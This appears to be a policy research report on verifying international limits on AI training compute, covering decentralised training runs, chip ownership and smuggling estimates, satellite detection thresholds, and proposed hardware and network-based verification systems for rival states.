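People use the term "distributed training" both when a single company coordinates the work across several data centres and when many people or organisations contribute chips and nobody is fully in charge. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose keeping "distributed" for the single company and calling the community version "decentralised". By their definitions, OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5, while contributors on different continents used decentralised training for INTELLECT-1 in 2024. No project had fully eliminated central coordination when they wrote.

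Companies split a training run across several sites mainly because enough electricity is easier to find in several places than in one. The largest runs were already drawing well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Splitting a run hardly weakens verification, because any verifier would already be watching the company and each site is still large. Inspectors would have to add up the work done at all the sites.

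Decentralised training is harder to stop because contributors can come and go without ending the run. An authority that wanted to halt it might find no single operator to contact or building to visit. Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognise this problem and have no clear solution. But they also see benefits. Owners of private records could help train a model without handing the records over, and people outside the largest companies would have more say in how AI develops. A government that banned all training over the internet would lose these benefits.

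### Why less frequent communication makes both possible

A large training run usually uses several copies of the model, each trained on a different part of the data. In conventional training, the copies combine their updates after every step so that they stay identical, which is why data centres need fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

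Newer methods let each copy work alone for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others, and they make the updates smaller. If the copies communicate every 50 steps and send a tenth as much each time, they need only a five-hundredth of the original traffic, about the largest reduction that Kryś and colleagues report. A company can use these methods to link distant data centres, and a community can use them to link much smaller groups of chips.

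With this saving, developers need more computation to get the same model, because the copies drift apart while they work separately, and an average of their updates is less useful than an update calculated jointly. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change how a developer can arrange its chips but do not reduce the number it needs. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can quickly adopt any technique that a decentralised project invents.

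### What open projects have trained so far

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest decentralised run to date. Anyone with suitable chips could join without approval, and a scoring system checked whether each contribution improved the model. A common approximation for the compute used in training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Fewer than 200 H100s running at full speed could have done that much computation in 30 days. The run was remarkable because of how its contributors connected their chips, and its size was modest.

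The table shows the same formula applied to three other open runs. Consilience is a project of the start-up Nous Research, and *Agora* (2026) describes the model Pluralis-8B.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved in advance |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved in advance |
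| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open to anyone |

Leading companies train their models with far more compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, nearly 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and the best models since then have probably used more compute.

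Covenant-72B is close in quality to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, as Import AI's *ImportAI 449* points out. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the Meta model. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. By the formula above, LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the newer model reached similar quality with a little over half the compute. But the field had almost three years to improve its data and methods between the two models. Even at the slow estimate of algorithmic progress, in which the compute needed falls threefold a year, a centralised developer in 2026 should have needed far less than half of LLaMA-2-70B's compute. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled, and they attribute the lower scores more to data and training choices than to the internet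 connections.

Two companies dispute the record. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and says it is now retraining the model in public. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed training at the 100-billion-parameter scale. A parameter count does not show how much training a model received, so neither claim by itself shows that anyone has used more compute than was used to train Covenant-72B.

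Pluralis-8B came later than Covenant-72B and is much smaller, but it may matter more to a verifier. Its 330 contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards on home or office internet connections, and each only ever held part of the model. The run lasted 40 days and was 63% as efficient as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. Covenant-72B relied on data-centre hardware, and each contributor was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so each contributor would have exceeded the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A chip registry would have listed the hardware behind Covenant-72B but very little of that behind Pluralis-8B.

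Rahman's modelling suggests that registering only large clusters would leave a gap, and that chip registries, memory limits and whistleblower programmes would narrow it. The modelling extrapolates far beyond any run so far.

It is uncertain how much computing power volunteers could supply. Folding@home, which borrowed people's computers for medical research, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. About 1,000 H100s have the same nominal speed, although the two figures use different number formats and training is a different kind of work. Consumer cards have become much faster since. Funding is also a limit, as Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the leading decentralised training companies by 2025, which would have bought fewer than 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

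According to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, decentralised runs are unlikely ever to use more compute than centralised ones, but they may narrow the gap. For verification, how a run compares with legal thresholds matters more than how it compares with the largest centralised runs. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft treaty would allow. All four runs in the table used more than 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training would begin under the treaty.

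### Three tasks for a verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a verifier must monitor every group of chips large enough to break the rule. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight treaty proposals they compared focus mostly on chips that inspectors can already see.

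Inspectors can still keep monitored chips compliant as the threshold falls. They can combine cameras, measuring devices and repeated calculations, and if they still have doubts, someone can cut the power to the whole building. A lower threshold makes monitoring more expensive because it covers more owners, but it does not make any single chip harder to monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten are almost as confident about new chips, because so few factories can make them. In the worst case, governments could stop production at any plant they couldn't track. If the threshold fell far enough, simpler chips from simpler factories might be enough for a violation, and someone might secretly build such a factory. But Koopmanschap and Barten think the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres that mattered at the same threshold.

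Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding existing chips to be the first task to fail. A verifier that cannot find them will monitor only the compute that owners choose to declare. Tracking new chips successfully would help a great deal, because the undeclared stock could not grow after the agreement began and the verifier would face one large search at the start instead of an ongoing one. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's searches, which could matter as much as the technology.

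### How small a site observers can find

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs so much cooling equipment that it stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites of this size, but that their chances drop sharply for smaller ones. A site a tenth as large looks much more like an ordinary commercial building. Observers also have more places to check at smaller sizes, as the table shows. The table's counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and cover only buildings labelled as data centres.

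| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide at or above this power | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Not practical |

The number of candidates matters because every method makes mistakes. Suppose a method correctly clears 99% of ordinary buildings and an agency applies it to a million of them. It would flag 10,000 buildings by mistake, too many to visit. If the agency added a second method that was equally accurate and failed for unrelated reasons, only about 100 ordinary buildings would be flagged by both. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten favour combining satellite images with sources such as electricity records, building permits, company documents and whistleblowers. But those sources also provide less evidence about small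 sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention.

Electricity records are also weak evidence of AI computing, because factories and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power around the clock too. A US agency has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. An unusual bill is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

Access may be a bigger obstacle to detection than the accuracy of the methods. A government can photograph another country from space without permission, but it needs permission to fly over it and help from local utilities to see electricity records. A verifier would therefore have the fewest methods available in the states it trusted least, where it would depend heavily on satellites and intelligence agencies.

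The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is quite uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it rests on a single analysis of public data, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and the test included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The real limit could be much lower, especially for intelligence agencies with better images and other sources.

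It could also be higher, because the analysis assumed that owners were not trying to hide their sites. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier could completely rule out an undeclared site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they believe one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Chips without a known owner or address

Ownership records can narrow the search before anyone looks at a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips as traced to an owner, but these figures are in H100-equivalents, the unit of computing capacity in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the number of physical chips could be quite different. One B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and an older Nvidia A100 as about a third of one, so a million untraced H100-equivalents could be some 430,000 B200s or about 3 million A100s.

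Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't tell a verifier where they are. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres held only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government could easily find more. Most of the remaining chips belong to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which could tell a verifier where they are.

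The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner are more worrying, but few are likely to be hidden. Chinese companies own about 1.1 million, and well-known smaller companies hold part of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Even that figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI calculates the "Other" category by subtracting the chips of known owners from total sales. Any mistake about a large owner therefore changes "Other" too. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100-equivalents. This error was as large as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. Public research can put a rough ceiling on the number of missing chips, but determining whether any are missing requires a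 registry.

### Allegations and estimates of chip smuggling

Some chips are certainly no longer accounted for in the seller's records. According to Asianet Newsable, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and had indicted three Chinese nationals in a similar case the previous November. These charges are allegations, as is most of the public evidence about smuggling.

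Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects twelve cases from indictments and news reports. Together they involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two unproven cases make up almost 90% of the total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, equal to about 141,000 H100s, and explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found when it catalogued the company's equipment. Nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. The only case that Epoch AI links to a plea deal involved about 1,800 H100s.

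Epoch AI estimated the true total in two ways. The first started with the alleged cases, reduced them to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased them to allow for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sold, which gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an overall middle estimate of 660,000.

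The range around that figure is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that about a quarter is, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. AI chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk calculated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for half of its own estimate.

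Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of the same mix of equipment as in the Supermicro allegations, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may already be in the list of alleged cases, so this estimate can't simply be added to the total for those cases.

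ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the compute available to China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is right, they make up almost a quarter of that total. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government may be able to find many that the United States has lost track of. It could declare them under a treaty, but American inspectors would have no export records to check the declaration against.

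### What unseen chips could and could not do

A million H100-equivalents would be a large amount of compute for one owner. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's main AI laboratory used about that much at the end of 2025. At full speed, a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in slightly more than a day.

Nobody is likely to have that many unseen chips in one place. A million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, which would make the site one of the largest data centres in the world. If the chips were instead in sites too small for satellites to find reliably, they would fill at least a hundred buildings, each with its own staff, suppliers and electricity bill. If each building had even a 3% chance of discovery in a year, and the chances were independent, the probability that inspectors would find at least one is

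1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others. Journalists reporting on smuggling found sellers who mostly handled between a few dozen and a few thousand chips at a time, which suggests that much of the untraced stock has many different owners. Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American companies. It therefore looks very difficult for a secret project to keep pace with the frontier, and it would get harder each year if new chips went only to monitored sites.

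A single small site with 1,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and 10²⁵ in about four months, but it would need more than three years for 10²⁶. Real training would take longer than these figures. A verifier could therefore accept missing some sites of this size if it enforced a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if the limit were 10²⁴. The site could also be useful without training anything, since it could run perhaps 30 copies of a large open-weight model at a few dozen chips per copy.

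The site would also become more useful to a violator over time, even without new chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model that would take the site more than three years to train today would take less than two weeks two years from now. The site would still be well behind the leading developers, but one undetected site could be enough to defeat a rule meant to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands.

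## Whether verification can cover older chips and distrustful states

An undeclared site matters less if its chips can report what they are doing, but hardly any chips in use today can do so in a way that a rival government would believe. Manufacturers could build a reporting mechanism into every new chip, but they can't rebuild the ones they have already sold. A state that distrusts the manufacturer may also reject the mechanism altogether.

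### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose the world starts with 20 million H100-equivalents, the estimated total at the end of 2025, and the total grows 3.3-fold a year. If a share c of new chips carries a working mechanism and owners never retire a chip, then after t years

reach = c × (1 − 1/3.3ᵗ).

The results below are this report's arithmetic. They assume that the verifier knows about every chip and may check it.

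| | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total, millions of H100-equivalents | 20 | 66 | 218 | 719 |
| Reach if all new chips carry a mechanism | 0% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| Compute without a mechanism, millions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reach if 80% of new chips carry one | 0% | 56% | 73% | 78% |
| Compute without a mechanism, millions | 20 | 29 | 60 | 160 |

If every new chip carries a verification mechanism, older chips fall to 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. But all 20 million H100-equivalents of older chips are still in use.

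If only 80% of new chips carry a mechanism, reach levels off just below 80%, however long the verifier waits. Nvidia and Google together supply about that share of new compute, so this is roughly what would happen if only they took part. The compute without a mechanism would also grow eightfold in three years, so a violator would have far more to choose from even as reach rose.

Growth may be slower than 3.3-fold a year. At the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports for recent additions, older chips would still make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. At either rate, a delay in introducing the mechanism would leave many more chips without it. With 3.3-fold growth, 218 million H100-equivalents would already be in use if manufacturers introduced it two years late.

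### How long old chips last

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, and it does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Few of today's chips are near that age, because at 3.3-fold annual growth about 70% of the stock is less than a year old. Three years from now, 14 million of the original 20 million H100-equivalents would still be running if every chip lasted four years, and more than 19 million would be if every chip lasted six.

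Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed their hardware would stay useful for about six years, according to the South China Morning Post, and many people now doubt that AI chips will stay useful that long. But Fortune (2025) reports that Google has eight-year-old TPUs still running at full capacity.

Developers usually stop training leading models on a chip before it stops working. Epoch AI examined five designs, from Nvidia's V100 onward, that developers no longer seem to use for the largest models. The median time from a chip's release to its last known use for one of the ten largest models was 3.9 years. By that measure, the H100, which was shipping by October 2022, would drop out of use for the largest models in about the autumn of 2026, though it would still be useful to someone pursuing a fixed level of capability.

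Old chips also change hands. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power gains by replacing them, because newer chips earn several times as much per kilowatt. Prices of old chips fall with each new generation, which brings in buyers who could not afford new ones. A verifier could lose track of a large holding as it is split into hundreds of small ones. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that verifiers check samples of chips from the time they are made until they are destroyed. Governments could also buy old chips and scrap them, which would become cheaper as prices fell.

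### What a verifier can add to chips already in use

The cheapest way to cover older chips is a software update, but it works only if the chip already has suitable features. According to TRT World, Nvidia planned to offer its location check first on Blackwell chips and was exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The product it later released, Fleet Intelligence, covers Hopper chips such as the H100, but without attestation.

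An H100 also contains counters that track its operations, memory use and power. Ansari suggests adapting them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. Their readings would be weak evidence if the owner were hostile, because Nvidia built the counters to find faults and the owner can access them through the firmware.

Some chips offer confidential computing, a protected mode in which the chip runs a program that both parties have approved and signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing private information. When Ansari reviewed the technology in April 2026, it did not yet support work spread over several AI chips, so it could not be used to verify a whole frontier training run.

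When a chip can't help verify its own use, a verifier can measure it from outside. The owner declares what the chips did, and the verifier estimates how long that work should have taken and how much power it should have used. Work that seems too slow, or power use that the declaration doesn't explain, suggests the chips were doing something else. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might need a sensor for every chip to keep the margin of error small, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

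That margin matters at large sites. At a site with 100,000 H100s, for example, readings accurate to within 5% could miss a month of undeclared work equal to the full output of 5,000 chips, which is more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside measurement suits the early years of an agreement, before a small share of the world's compute is enough to cause serious harm.

A verifier can also re-run parts of the declared work on its own computers, as in Shavit's scheme, to check whether the declaration is accurate. The sensors help the verifier check whether it is complete.

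Inspectors can cover chips of any age. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten could place only 15% at known large sites. Inspectors could start at those 86 sites without any new technology if every host government agreed. The remaining 56% is spread over sites that nobody has catalogued publicly.

### A complete system for rival states

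*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed attempt to combine these remedies. Cankaya assumes that the inspected state works with all its companies to break the rules, and that the inspecting state works with all of its own to steal secrets. The system should fit existing data centres, use parts already on sale, and take weeks or months to install. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

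Each group of chips sits inside a guarded perimeter, and everything it sends or receives passes over a few monitored links. On each link, a simple device that nobody can reprogram computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those hashes to the verifier. The owner keeps the data in the building and can recompute the hashes to confirm that the device sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes this part of the system separately.

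Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The owner sends the data to at least three small computer clusters in a sealed room at the same facility. The owner trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation, and checks whether it followed the rules, such as a rule to use only approved models. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it normally reveals only which hashes passed. If the clusters disagree, or the owner can't produce the data, an investigation begins.

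Cankaya argues that this arrangement favours the verifier because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. The system is also practical because the verifier can check a random sample of the work. If 3,000 random checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the recorded work broke the rules, however much work there was.

But a small share can still be a lot of compute. If the verifier spread those 3,000 checks over 20 million H100-equivalents, the 0.1% it could not rule out would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. The verifier would therefore have to check each large site thoroughly enough to rule out a violation there.

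*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that does not require repeating a computation exactly. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts the data that left the site. A better prediction leaves less room in that data for the results of undeclared work.

### Problems the draft leaves open

The system would be easier to apply to the use of finished models than to training, because chips exchange far more data with one another during training. To cover training, a verifier would need either a much larger perimeter or a way to monitor very fast internal links. In a discussion below the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with the use of models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards. A treaty that limits training compute, as several proposals do, would have to rely on other evidence in the meantime.

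Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya proposes recording the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests the chips handled together. One reader objected that a single software update could stop the results from matching, and that strict requirements would drive even honest users to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that several widely used programs for running models already give repeatable results. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

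The draft does not settle what should happen after a failed check. A mismatch could mean cheating, a broken part or a software error. Some checks would depend on AI programs to determine whether a use was permitted, and these programs will sometimes be wrong. Frequent false alarms may lead inspectors to dismiss real ones, and treating every alarm as a violation could make the agreement collapse. The two states would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate, including how much extra information the owner must reveal.

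Like Shavit's scheme, the system covers only declared chips. Cankaya agrees that it needs reliable chip tracking, which the draft leaves out, and considers tracking a more political than technical problem.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several parts of a verification system separately, mostly in conditions where nobody was trying to cheat. Cankaya exactly reproduced the output of a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, by simulating the order in which the original chip did its arithmetic. In tests that Ansari cites, software used data such as power and network use to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software against owners trying to fool it, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for methods that use power readings alone.

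Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, because the owner would not have to reveal any data. Ammann and Dalrymple thought this kind of cryptography required too much computation for AI. In one test that Cankaya describes, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, a verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests involved violations. For a model 100 times as large, each proof would take about ten times as much computation.

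Training is harder to verify. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs could work for the largest training runs, but they state that no technical means of verifying training exists yet.

These results make Cankaya's design plausible, particularly for running models. They provide little evidence of how it would perform against a hostile state, because nobody has assembled the whole system and asked a skilled team to defeat it.

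### Twenty mechanisms by readiness

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms by how close each is to being used. A few appear at more than one level because their simple versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
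| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training that starts only when several governments sign, limits on links built into chips |

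Ansari then asked which of these mechanisms would suit domestic rules, a deal between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, or voluntary action by companies. Domestic rules can rely mostly on mechanisms that already exist. Ansari concluded that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, above all on-chip counting, proof of training and enforcement in hardware.

Developing the verification features might take 18 months to four years, and it might take another four years before enough chips had them. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more, which would mean 2032 at the earliest. In Ansari's pessimistic case, chipmaking will have spread too widely by about 2032 for governments to require these features. In the optimistic case, governments can still require them until about 2036.

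The outlook for a treaty is less bleak than this suggests, because inspections, power monitoring and chip registries also suit a treaty well and are all deployable or close to it. In addition, the long timetable applies to features inside new chips. Ansari's list does not include devices like Cankaya's, which record network traffic at existing sites and could give governments useful evidence years earlier if they work. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, as Ansari acknowledges, and secret projects may be further ahead.

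### China's objection to American features

China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, or hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. Nvidia denies this, according to TRT World. Security specialists told the outlet that engineers can build location checks without weakening a chip or exposing its owner's data.

China has grounds for concern even if Nvidia is telling the truth. The chip's security features normally accept only low-level software that Nvidia has approved, and Nvidia has to obey American law. If the chip also needed a licence to keep running, as some American proposals would require, its Chinese owner would depend on a rival government to keep using it.

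Nvidia also cannot prove its denial that its chips contain backdoors. Researchers have shown that someone can alter a chip during manufacture in ways nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronic systems. An independent audit of Nvidia's chips could find a backdoor but could not rule one out.

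The United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues note that Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing features, but American inspectors would have little reason to believe a signed report from a chip that a Chinese company designed and made. A mechanism controlled by either country can therefore support that country's own export rules or domestic law, but it is poor evidence in an agreement between the two.

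### What both sides could inspect

Baker and colleagues suggest designing monitoring devices that both sides could trust. The two states would use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and perhaps develop it together. Each could watch the devices being made, scan them, and take a random sample apart. Sealed cases would show signs of tampering, and strict limits on what a device could transmit would protect the owner's secrets. This approach is more realistic for a small sensor than for an AI chip, whose maker guards its design and puts speed ahead of security.

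Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever share a trusted chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under Cankaya's plan, each state brings its own computers, and the two have to trust only parts that do no computing. The most important is an optical splitter, which joins strands of glass so that both sides receive the same signal. An inspector can check the splitter under a microscope.

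This avoids the hardest technical problem but needs people and cameras to guard the equipment at all times. The sealed room would need the most protection, because it holds private data next to computers that the verifier built, and even a few leaked bits could matter. CIVET, an arms control system, is a modest precedent. It uses jointly developed software to analyse readings from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

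Neither approach requires the equipment to withstand every attack. Ansari argues that a state could alter individual chips in a specialist laboratory but could not realistically alter thousands. A treaty could therefore rely on equipment that reveals tampering and inspections to check it, as the IAEA does. Tampering at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect every chip in a production run, which is another reason to keep the verifier's equipment separate from the AI chips.

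### Smaller states and rules they did not write

Other countries might still reject an arrangement that satisfied both the United States and China. Ansari expects countries that import advanced chips to resist features that let a foreign authority track or disable their data centres, and cites scholars who report worries about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. Countries with little compute of their own also have little influence over the rules. Nuclear inspections are a less reassuring comparison here, because the IAEA works with each member's consent and cannot switch off a reactor.

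Smaller states would also find it hard to check the largest powers themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. But a smaller state could not rely on this if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations or to enforce a rule only against everyone else.

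Technical design can partly answer this objection. A system that only gathers evidence gives its operators less power than one that can also disable chips. In Cankaya's sealed room, a country outside the rivalry could supply the third cluster, so no result would leave without its agreement. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips among several governments, and such a design would still not settle which governments took part or who chose them.
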